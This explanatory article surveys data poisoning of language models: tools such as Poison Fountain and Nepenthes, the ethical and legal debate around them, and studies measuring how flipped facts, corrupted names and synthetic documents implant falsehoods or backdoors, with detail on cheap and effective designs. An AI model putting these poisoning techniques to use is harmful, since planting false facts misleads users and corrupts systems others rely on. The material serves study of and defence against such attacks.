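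The same variety probably makes the poison weaker, because an error that doesn't repeat is unlikely to outweigh the accurate pages on its subject. According to Red Hot Cyber, the project drew on October 2025 research from Anthropic, which found that a small number of malicious documents could change a model's behaviour. But Anthropic's researchers planted a backdoor by using the same trigger phrase in every poisoned document. A commenter in atomic128's thread asked how text that changes every time could achieve anything so specific. Poison Fountain might instead make a model slightly more error-prone in general, but the Anthropic experiment is not evidence for that.

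### Checking the poison by hand

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the output is as faulty as the project promises. Three members of the team each read all 322 documents in a random sample, 158 of text and 164 of code. They counted a document as defective if it made a false factual claim, contained broken logic, or misused or invented an API (the set of commands that one piece of software offers to others). They decided each case by majority.

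| | Text | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents read | 158 | 164 | 322 |
| At least one defect | 69.6% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Broken logic | 62.7% | 56.7% | 59.6% |

In addition, 41.8% of the text documents stated a fabricated fact, and 57.9% of the code documents misused a real API.

The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often annotators agree, $P_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $P_e$:

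$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Annotators who labeled 68% of documents defective at random would agree about 56% of the time, so the team's kappa of 0.92 implies that any two of its annotators agreed on roughly 96% of documents.

Some of the defects look like deliberate entity corruption. One fluent news item describes a weather delay in a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros" (the real Astros play in Houston). A piece of technical documentation refers to Python 3.20, a version that doesn't exist. One code sample has two branches swapped, so the program tries to record a value only when it has none. Other defects are plain nonsense, such as "serves success, your not your comfort", which the researchers count as broken logic, although a reader would notice it at once.

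An earlier sample, which a commenter posted in atomic128's thread, shows that some of the faults would be easy to catch. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and then subtracts a satellite's altitude of 552 kilometres where it should add it. The program next needs the angle whose sine is

$$\frac{7381}{7381 - 552} \approx 1.08$$

No real angle has a sine above 1, so the program would stop with an error when run, but someone skimming the code might miss the problem.

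The audit is good evidence that Poison Fountain produces many faulty documents, but the researchers found no defect in almost a third of the documents they checked, and fewer than half of the text documents contained a fabricated fact. The researchers did not audit genuine documentation and code in the same way, and real code also has bugs, so some of the defects they found may not have been planted.

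They also gave their definitions to six language models to see whether they could do the audit. The best reached a kappa of only 0.57 with the human labels. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of documents, close to the human figure, but often not the same documents the humans flagged. The models were worst at faults that require reading a whole document. All six are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

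### Consent and bargaining

People who run these tools justify them in several ways, which support different kinds of tool. Weeks tells anyone with a public website that AI companies are "already stealing your work" and offers Miasma as a way to fight back. A commenter in atomic128's thread went further and compared poisoning to the copy protection on films and music, because companies that take data without paying get poison instead of the real data that paying companies get.

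Another commenter replied that Poison Fountain's website proposes no such deal. This seriously weakens the bargaining argument, because a threat gives someone leverage only if they will withdraw it for payment, and Poison Fountain's members want to damage AI whether or not anyone pays. An individual publisher could offer the deal, but its poisoned pages might remain in archives after a settlement.

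Site owners also complain about the cost of serving crawlers. 404 Media reports that Anthropic's scraper visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day. LWN, a Linux news site with more than 750,000 items in its system, describes how repeated downloads of its archive can add up to overwhelming traffic. This is a good argument for blocking or trapping crawlers, but it doesn't justify giving them false text, because a maze of true statements wastes a scraper's time just as well.

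### Protest and fear of AI

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), reprinted from The Conversation, defends poisoning as a modern form of civil disobedience and industrial sabotage. It mentions Rosa Parks, who refused to give up a bus seat under Alabama's segregation laws, and hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The comparison with Parks is weak, because she acted in public and poison works best when nobody notices it. The hotel workers are a closer match, but their example raises the main objection to poisoning, which is that it can harm the people who use AI, just as the salt spoiled the guests' coffee.

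In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026), who writes a Polish blog about digital humanities, answers the essay on other grounds. Wilkowski doubts that such attacks count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work, because tricking one user's chatbot changes little. The company eventually updates its defences, and the tools keep improving. Wilkowski thinks an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some critical purposes.

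People who think AI threatens humanity may want to make it useless. One commenter in atomic128's thread objected that the companies would carry on regardless and that poisoning would only make their models less stable and less safe. Another replied that the longer AI stays worse, the more time people have to take real action against it. That argument depends on poisoning slowing development enough to outweigh the added danger from the models people use in the meantime. Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain slows development at all.

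### Harm to other people

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that poisoning could harm hospitals and banks, whose systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks than the big chatbots. When a commenter in atomic128's thread worried that someone might die after asking a chatbot for medical advice, another replied that relying on one is already unsafe. That may be a good reason to warn people, but it doesn't justify making the advice worse.

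The companies poisoners most want to hurt are probably the best protected. They can afford large teams to check their data, and they hold crawls from before these tools existed. University groups and small firms depend more on public archives and open datasets, some of which already contain a little of the tools' output. One commenter feared that poisoning would strengthen the few companies that already dominate AI. Crawling also has uses that most poisoners don't oppose. Tori Noble, in an essay from Techdirt's *scraping* pages, points out that historical archives, researchers and journalists depend on it, while accepting that AI bots can strain websites.

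Defenders reply that crawler operators are to blame if their crawlers ignore a warning. In *Nepenthes tarpit* (2025), a site owner describes training the babble on Homer's *Iliad* and banning all crawlers in robots.txt, so that the trap would catch only those that broke the rule. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for web forums, also warns crawlers away by default. Such warnings answer much of the objection, but not all owners give them. Zhang and colleagues found that the public Nepenthes site's robots.txt file left the maze open to every crawler. Poison Fountain's own server returned generated text even when they requested robots.txt, so a crawler that checked for rules there would have received poison instead.

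### Doubtful legality

A website owner can argue that publishing nonsense on their own site is ordinarily lawful and that nobody forced the crawler to fetch it. The developers' statements weaken that defence because they could help an AI company prove intent in a lawsuit. Aaron B's website calls Nepenthes "deliberately malicious code intended to cause harmful activity", and Poison Fountain's stated aim is to inflict damage. The company would still have to prove that the text had harmed it, which would be difficult if its filters had removed the text.

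A website that forwards someone else's output takes a further risk. A commenter in atomic128's thread warned that the site's owner could be hosting material that the service's operator didn't want to host. Weeks tells Miasma's users that he can't guarantee the safety of Poison Fountain's content, and that they are responsible for obeying the law and their hosting provider's rules. If the service invented a crime and attributed it to a real person, that person might sue, and the false statement would be on the website owner's pages.

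## False facts in training text

Fact-flipping is narrower than the mixture that Poison Fountain serves. A statement counts as flipped if it has a true version, the person who changed it knew the truth, and the result reads as naturally as the original. For example, a site owner who knows that the local bridge opened in 1932 but tells crawlers 1951 has flipped a fact. Changing a year is also entity corruption, so the two labels overlap.

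This definition leaves out several kinds of bad text. Pickering's "You can't melt these crawlers" is too strange to teach a model anything false about crawlers. A hoax about an invented person, such as Alice in the canary-token study, does not replace a true fact. Planted praise for one carmaker over another may be unfair, but it is hard to prove false.

An honest error can have the same wording as a deliberately flipped fact, and a model learns from both in the same way. Honest errors were common before anyone began poisoning text on purpose. *TruthfulQA* (2021) calls false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training data "imitative falsehoods". In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched open training corpora for 12 disputed medical associations, such as the one between vaccines and autism. They found that a "non-negligible portion" of documents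 supported disputed claims, which models could repeat.

An owner can falsify a fact by negating it ("the bridge did not open in 1932"), changing a quantity ("the bridge opened in 1951"), or changing a relation ("the bridge closed in 1932"). Reversing a cause and its effect also changes a relation. A model probably learns some of these changes better than others, even though they are equally easy to write.

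### One false copy against many true ones

After each prediction in training, a model adjusts itself so that the word that actually came next becomes more likely. Every page about the bridge therefore affects the same prediction. Suppose that $n_t$ pages continue "The bridge opened in" with 1932 and $n_f$ pages continue it with 1951. If the model gives 1951 a probability of $q$ and 1932 the remaining $1-q$, its total penalty on these pages is

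$$L(q) = -n_f \ln q - n_t \ln(1-q)$$

The penalty is smallest when the probability equals the share of false copies:

$$q = \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_t}$$

If 401 pages give the year and one owner changes theirs to a false one, the false year gets a probability of 1/401, or about 0.25%. If only 12 pages give the year and ten of them give the false year, it gets 10/12, or about 83%. The same number of false pages has far more effect on an obscure fact than on a famous one.

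Flipping an existing page also has more effect than adding a new one, because it removes a true copy. If three pages give the right year, flipping one raises the false year's probability to a third, while adding a fourth page with the false year raises it only to a quarter.

Users see a chatbot's answers but not their probabilities. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would never give 1951 in the first example and would always give it in the second. A chatbot that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities would give 1951 about once in 400 answers in the first example, and few people would notice.

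The calculation assumes that every copy counts equally. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a version of that assumption by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect worked solutions. When each problem had one correct solution and one that followed a consistent false rule, the models did not favor the correct one. A model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) assigned 49.3% of the probability to the correct solution when the two solutions had equal length.

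Inconsistent errors were less effective. The table shows results for models of the same size when the wrong solutions contained random errors.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share for the correct solution if every copy counted equally | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

This suggests that ten site owners who each invent a different year for the bridge would do less damage than ten who agree on 1951. For the same reason, a propaganda network with one story probably does more damage than Poison Fountain. When 60% of the solutions in a corpus followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%.

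The advantage of true text over random errors was modest, and on the main corpus it did not appear in models with fewer than 86 million parameters. It persisted in models of up to about three billion parameters, which are still small by commercial standards. True text did have a slight advantage over one consistent false rule of a different design, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

### Overwriting what a model already knows

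Developers often update a finished model by training it on newer text, a step called continued pretraining. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether false text at this stage could replace facts that a model had already learned. They used four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 52 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. For example, the two answers for the fastest animal were the cheetah and the tiger, and those for the atomic number of gold were 79 and 78.

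The researchers wrote each answer into many passages in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. They varied the share of passages that gave the wrong answer. Training ran for 12,000 steps of four passages each, or roughly 900 passages per question.

| Passages with the false answer | Answers that repeated it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

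According to the abstract, poisoning of 50–100% flips more than 55% of responses, but the detailed results show this only at 90% and above. Typically, 25–35% of answers matched neither option. Excluding these, the false answer's share at 50% poisoning was between 36% and 51%, close to or a little below what counting copies predicts.

The models' original training data probably contained far more than 900 passages that call the cheetah the fastest animal, yet 900 new passages were often enough to displace such facts. Text that is concentrated late in training can therefore influence a model far out of proportion to its share of the training data. The models' preferences stayed stable for long stretches and then flipped quickly. When all the passages were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps.

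The false answers spread beyond the wording of the training passages. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave unclear answers more often than the specific false one. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which is surprising if well-known facts have more true text supporting them. The test had only 52 questions, so this pattern may depend on which facts the researchers chose.

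These conditions are very different from an ordinary site owner's. The training corpus contained only passages about the chosen questions, whereas a developer's update would mix one altered page with a huge amount of unrelated text. An owner who falsifies one page about cheetahs contributes one passage instead of 900, and the same update will probably include true pages about cheetahs.

### A small dose of medical misinformation

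In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public training dataset. They replaced some of its text with medical misinformation written by a language model, then trained new models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make harmful medical answers more likely. In one test, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content about vaccines by 4.8%.

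This seems to contradict the calculation in which one false copy among 401 barely matters, but the percentages measure different things. The false articles made up 0.001% of all the text and a much larger share of the text about vaccines. If the corpus had contained ten million tokens of accurate text about vaccines, for example, one million false tokens would have made up

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10} \approx 9\%$$

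of the text on that subject. A poison rate for a whole corpus therefore reveals little about how strongly a false fact competes with the true one.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their program extracts the medical terms in an answer, identifies the relationship stated between them, and flags the statement if the graph doesn't contain that relationship.

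The check caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall $R$, the share of harmful content that the check catches, with precision $P$, the share of its warnings that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one warning in five was a false alarm. The check also stops falsehoods from reaching the user without removing them from the model. It suits medicine because experts have compiled large databases of medical relationships, but no such database covers facts such as the opening dates of local bridges.

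An attacker could afford 2,000 articles, but a blogger is unlikely to have that many pages about vaccines. The researchers also put the articles straight into the dataset, so none of them had to get past a crawler or a filter. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a different attack, which inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights rather than its training text. That requires access to the model, which site owners don't have.

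### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to accept something false, for example to test how it behaves in a situation they can't stage. They have a language model write thousands of documents that treat the false fact as true, then train the target model on them. They say the target "believes" the fact if it answers and acts as though the fact were true.

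In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They then tested how deeply the model had absorbed the fact. They gave it tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and they had another model argue with it over four turns. They also checked whether its internal activity for the false fact resembled its activity for true statements.

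Most of the plausible facts passed these tests. The model used them in related tasks and defended them in debate. In a separate test with a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were fragile. A model might use the false law to solve a physics problem, then identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. The probability a model initially gave the false answer predicted nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

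Belief in a false fact usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For plausible facts, far fewer distinct documents were enough if each was repeated more often. For one highly implausible fact, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same reduced belief from 80% to 50%.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More varied documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but made it much better at applying the fact in related reasoning. A poisoner who copies one page with a flipped fact to hundreds of web addresses might therefore get a model to repeat the fact but not to reason with it much.

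The documents also worked better when they agreed with one another and stated the false fact clearly. It made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A blogger's page may therefore influence a model as much as a university's if both are in the training data, although a careful reader would treat them differently.

An ordinary website owner would still struggle to reproduce these results. Generating the documents costs only $16 to $80 per fact, but the owner would have to publish tens of thousands of them and get a developer to collect them. In the experiment, the synthetic documents made up half of the training mix, and the researchers added no documents supporting the true fact. Enough exposure can make a model hold a false fact firmly, but the results don't show that one website can provide it.

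### Labels, negation and relations

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model learns less from false text that is labelled as false. They started every document with a notice saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something untrue. The notice weakened the model's belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. A longer notice that listed the false statements worked no better. The model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked about them, but it still learned their content.

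The researchers prevented the model from believing the false fact only when they trained it on conversations that explicitly told it to pretend the fact was true. When they removed the instructions, the model gave the true answer again. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective at preventing the belief. A site owner who labels a false page to protect human readers therefore can't assume that the label will also protect a model.

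Unlike a label, a negated sentence denies the fact directly. But models handle negation badly when they answer questions. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes older models that often ignored the word "not" and completed "A robin is not a" with "bird". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models still gave the original answer to a negated question in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

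If models learn from negation as poorly as they respond to it, negation is probably the weakest way to flip a fact. "The bridge did not open in 1932" still puts the bridge next to its correct year and offers no other year to learn, whereas "The bridge opened in 1951" supplies a specific false one. None of these studies trained a model on negated facts, so the weakness of negation is only an inference.

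Wrong relations may last longer than wrong numbers. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied false Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The posts said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. They changed both a number, from 24 to more than 180, and a relation, from legal action of various kinds to arrest for arson.

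The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 short passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected posts or on neutral text. They then asked each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts, 10 of which didn't mention arson. Over three training runs, the model claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

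The model often repeated the arson story after it had stopped giving the number. This may be because the story is relevant to many questions about the fires, while the number is relevant to only a few. The researchers also varied the count and the wording separately, and the misleading wording led the model to claim there had been arson arrests even when the passages gave the correct count of 24. The evidence covers one news event and a few dozen answers, and the number of assertions varied between training runs from two to eight per 12 answers.

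### From a false answer to a bad decision

Most of these experiments measure success by asking the model about the false fact. Tian and Rizoiu also measured whether a model that gives the false answer acts on it. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching copies on true statements. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the poisoned models preferred the false one in 95.8–100% of tests.

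The researchers then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards, each naming a city. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and chooses the card that best fits the answers. The questions overlap so that one wrong answer doesn't change the result. The program never changes, so any difference in its choices must come from the model.

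| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Game picks false capital: true training / false training | Game picks correct capital: true training / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 84.2% / 78.9% |

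One model almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but it led the program to choose that capital in only a small minority of games. The training statements were short and followed templates, so this fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that models need varied documents about a fact to use it in related reasoning. The false statements also caused mistakes other than the planted ones. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, but choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, because a mixture of true and false answers can lead the program to a third city. Later training on the true capitals restored the direct answers but not the decisions that depended on them.

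The results are less encouraging for a site owner who wants to make a model worse in general. Tian and Rizoiu tested one poisoned model on 14,042 questions across many subjects, and it scored 4.39 points lower than before. A copy trained on the true capitals lost almost as much. The 0.31-point difference is small enough to be chance, so the extra training itself, rather than the false facts, probably caused most of the decline.

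Training a model on false facts may also cause wider damage that standard tests miss. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, each on one false fact, using 10,000 synthetic documents per copy. The copies kept their scores on three standard tests but became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a fictional river. The researchers did not report results for matching copies trained on single true facts, so the cause may be heavy training on one subject rather than the falsehood.

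Churina and colleagues compared poisoned models with models that had received continued training without poison, and found much larger losses on a test of commonsense reasoning. However, their seven-billion-parameter models improved on a test of formal logic after the same poisoning, so the results are hard to describe as general damage. The results also came from training on a corpus that contained little besides the 52 questions.

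## Corrupted names, dates and places

Entity corruption changes who, where, when or how many in a text and leaves the rest accurate. Poison Fountain's "Fort Worth Astros" is one example. Another changes only the founder's name in the true sentence "Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993".

| Change | Altered text | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent swap | Every altered page names Lisa Su, of the rival chipmaker AMD | A false link between Su and Nvidia's founding |
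| Random swap | Each altered page names a different wrong founder | Noise, which makes the model less sure who founded Nvidia |
| Misspelling | "Jenson Hwang co-founded Nvidia in 1993" | A spurious new person, or just another spelling of the old one |

The misspelling is probably the weakest of the three. An unfamiliar spelling is usually split into different tokens, so a model could treat "Jenson Hwang" as someone new. But the rest of the sentence still points to the real founder, and ordinary web text is full of accidental typos. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) cites earlier research in which models favoured well-written text with fewer spelling errors, so a page of misspelled names may influence a model less than a clean one. None of the experiments below tested misspelled names.

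The consistent swap is also a flipped fact, but the misspelling isn't, because a reader would still understand the sentence the same way. A flipped fact that changes only a relation isn't entity corruption, because it leaves every name and number unchanged.

Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment shows that a model can learn a false number without learning a false relation. Some of their training passages gave the inflated count of 183 but correctly described charges rather than arrests. Models trained on these passages repeated that figure in 41.7% of answers and never claimed that police had arrested people for arson.

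A false number can also skew a model's answers after the model stops repeating it. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on the false posts how many people faced charges, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is 24, so a correct reply is below both. Between two points in training, replies giving exactly the false figure of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 because the models had moved to other large numbers. Models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 wrong, so the false posts explain only part of the error.

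### Why the wrong copies need to agree

Suppose twelve pages name Nvidia's founder, and five of them correctly name Jensen Huang. If the other seven all name Lisa Su, her name appears on more pages than his. If those seven each name a different person, Huang's is still the most common name, with five pages to one for each of the others.

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, a preprint on small factual changes in otherwise true text, offer a more mechanical explanation. They treat part of a model as a lookup table. A matrix of weights $W$ turns a key $k$, such as "founder of Nvidia", into a value $Wk$ that represents the answer. Training on a page with the wrong value $v$ changes the output by

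$$\Delta(Wk) = \gamma \lVert k \rVert^2 (v - Wk)$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the training step. Each change moves the output from the current answer towards the wrong one. When every page has the same $v$, the changes add up. When the errors vary, Peng and colleagues argue, the changes roughly cancel.

They can't cancel completely if all the errors concern the same subject. The average change is then

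$$\gamma \lVert k \rVert^2 (\bar{v} - Wk)$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the wrong values. Even if the wrong values cancel and $\bar{v}$ is close to zero, the term $-Wk$ remains, and it weakens the correct answer. Random swaps could therefore make a model less certain about Nvidia's founder without teaching it any particular wrong name.

Pham and colleagues studied what happens inside a model that has learned two conflicting versions of a fact. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people, gave half of them a second biography that differed only in the person's university or employer, and continued training four small open models on the result. In one of these, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, confidence in an answer grew through most of the layers, as it did in a copy trained without the conflicting biographies. In roughly the last eight layers, confidence kept rising in the copy but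 fell in the model trained on the conflicting biographies, as probability moved to a competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern. So a model need not settle on one version when two are equally common, and a corrupted date or name may appear in only some of its answers.

Models also seem to remember fluent falsehoods longer than gibberish. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted new text during training and tracked how long models remembered it. Facts that contradicted common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of training steps, while models forgot randomly jumbled text much sooner. A page with one swapped name is much more like the contradictory facts than the jumbled text.

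### Why obscure subjects are more exposed

An obscure person or place has few accurate pages to outweigh a false one, and models are already less accurate on such subjects. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appeared in one model's training data, the more likely the model was to recall it correctly.

This tendency has many exceptions. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and tested it every 20,000 steps. Between tests, the model forgot some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times, and it learned about 8% of facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to ten times. A model that can sometimes learn a true fact from ten or fewer passages can presumably learn a false one from as few if nothing contradicts it.

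Peng and colleagues propose two further reasons why famous subjects resist corruption. First, a famous fact appears so often in training data that a model may store it in several places, and a few false examples damage only some of them. Second, a model links a famous subject to many related ones, such as Nvidia to graphics chips, gaming and AMD, and these links may help it recover the right answer if one fails.

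*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models recognise a fact more readily when its subject is a common entity and its object is a rare one than when the same fact is stated the other way round. A false link between a famous company and an obscure engineer might therefore appear when a user asks about the company but not when they ask about the engineer.

### The Poison Pills experiments

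To test the effect of fame, Peng and colleagues chose ten pairs of topics, each with one famous and one obscure member of the same field, such as Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor, a much less known chipmaker. They took true articles on each topic and changed one date, place or name, making the same change in every document. For example, they changed Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990, or its headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento. They then reworded the articles, turned them into questions and answers, and used them to fine-tune open models, which means briefly training a finished model further.

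They measured the damage as the rise in the share of wrong answers about the altered detail:

$$\Delta E = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all answers}} - E_{\text{base}}$$

where $E_{\text{base}}$ is the share of wrong answers before the poisoning. The first row of the table gives this rise for Llama 3.1 8B. The other rows show how much larger the rise was in one condition than in another.

| Result with 200 poisoned samples | Famous topics | Obscure topics |
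|---|---|---|
| Rise in wrong answers | 34.9 points | 53.6 points |
| Models with 7–8 billion parameters, compared with 70–72 billion | 37.2% larger | 63.6% larger |
| Pruned or distilled models, compared with the originals | 17.6% larger | 25.5% larger |
| One consistent change, compared with random changes in several places | 32.8% larger | 65.4% larger |

Doing the same damage took about 40% fewer poisoned samples for obscure topics than for famous ones. In the test behind the last row, poisoned samples made up 1% of the training data. Its result supports the argument that wrong copies work best when they agree with each other.

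Pruning removes some of a model's weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Peng and colleagues conclude that compressing a model with these methods removes the redundancy that protects a fact. But their compressed models were smaller than the originals (8 billion parameters against 15 billion in one comparison, 51 billion against 70 billion in another), and smaller models did worse even without compression, so the results can't separate the effect of compression from that of size.

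The poisoning barely affected scores on standard tests. After 250 poisoned samples, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 68.3 to 67.1. When the target was famous, the errors spread to related subjects. By the time wrong answers about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, those about AMD had risen by about 15. Obscure targets were easier to corrupt, but the errors spread less. A rise of about 65 points for these targets came with a rise of less than 7.5 points for neighbouring subjects.

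$\Delta E$ counts every wrong answer, including ones that don't match the planted error. The preprint also reports no comparison with models fine-tuned on the same questions with true answers, so some of the extra errors on obscure topics may come from the fine-tuning itself, as most of the general decline in Tian and Rizoiu's models did.

Churina and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with common facts shifting more than specialised ones. Their models saw hundreds of passages per question, which may have been enough to overcome any protection a famous fact has, and they did not pair famous and obscure subjects within a field. Peng and colleagues' design is a better test of fame, but it covers only ten pairs of topics. Obscure subjects are probably more exposed on the web, mainly because they have fewer accurate pages. It is less certain whether the same amount of poison also shifts a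 model's answers more easily on obscure facts than on famous ones.

### Planting names in poems and stories

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a few examples can make a model mention a chosen entity. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, a poem or story included a particular year, animal, place or personal name. An attack succeeded if the model later put the entity into new poems or stories without being asked.

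This shows how repetition and the type of entity affect what a model learns. It isn't entity corruption in the strict sense, because a poem that mentions Guatemala for no reason contains no false fact. Results varied widely across more than 200 combinations of model and poison. The average success rate on the main task, writing a poem from a title, was 38.8%, but 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the poison that worked best on them. On average, the models mentioned the entity in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks.

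Repetition within each example made the largest difference. The average success rate was 57.7% when a poisoned poem named the same entity five times and 26.0% when it named the entity once. A model may likewise learn a false name better from a web page that repeats it throughout than from one that gives it once.

With five mentions per example, a single fixed year appeared in 64.5% of new poems and a single fixed personal name in 50.4%. When the poison used varying entities from one category, success rose to 77.9% for years but fell to 12.7% for names. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, yet the models used an average of 39. They had learned to include some year from the category, whereas with names they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. A mixture of wrong names may therefore teach a model very little, but a mixture of wrong years could teach it a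 looser habit, such as placing events in roughly the wrong period. *PoisonForge* did not test that, since its years were added to poems and were not answers to questions.

Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones in this benchmark, though they were in Peng and colleagues' tests. The two studies measured different things, and a larger model may retain known facts better but still learn a stylistic habit just as easily.

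### No test on scraped text

Both studies fine-tuned finished models on data the researchers chose, so neither shows what corrupted names on web pages would do in pretraining. Peng and colleagues mixed their poison with 49 or 99 times as much clean text from Wikipedia. The damage was smaller, but the gap between famous and obscure topics remained. However, they did not choose the clean text to cover the same topics, so it diluted the poison without necessarily contradicting it. Training data from the web would include pages with the right founding date as well as pages with the wrong one.

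The success rate also depends on the training method. Both studies relied mainly on LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When Sun, Suri and colleagues trained all the weights, as pretraining does, the average success rate fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. They think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence, but their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which could explain part of the gap. In a separate test, success fell from 38.6% to 17.7% when they trained models to predict the instructions as well as the responses, which is closer to how pretraining works.

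No published experiment appears to have put corrupted names, dates or places into scraped web text, passed it through a curation pipeline and pretrained a model on what was left. Zhang and colleagues examined the text that Poison Fountain produces but did not train a model on it.

The closest test of this tactic is a small one by Krestnikov, who trained models from scratch on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Half of the text was accurate. In the other half, software had replaced the names, places, dates and numbers, either at random or by a fixed rule that turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Krestnikov then gave each model true and corrupted versions of 2,000 new paragraphs and recorded which version the model assigned a higher probability.

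Models trained on the fixed rule preferred the true version in only 46–49% of pairs, which is about chance. Models trained on random swaps preferred it in 70–72%, but Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this apparent resistance to noise. A typical paragraph had eight replaced entities, each with many possible substitutes, so any one corrupted version was very unlikely. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data, with no preference for truth, would have chosen the true version nearly every time.

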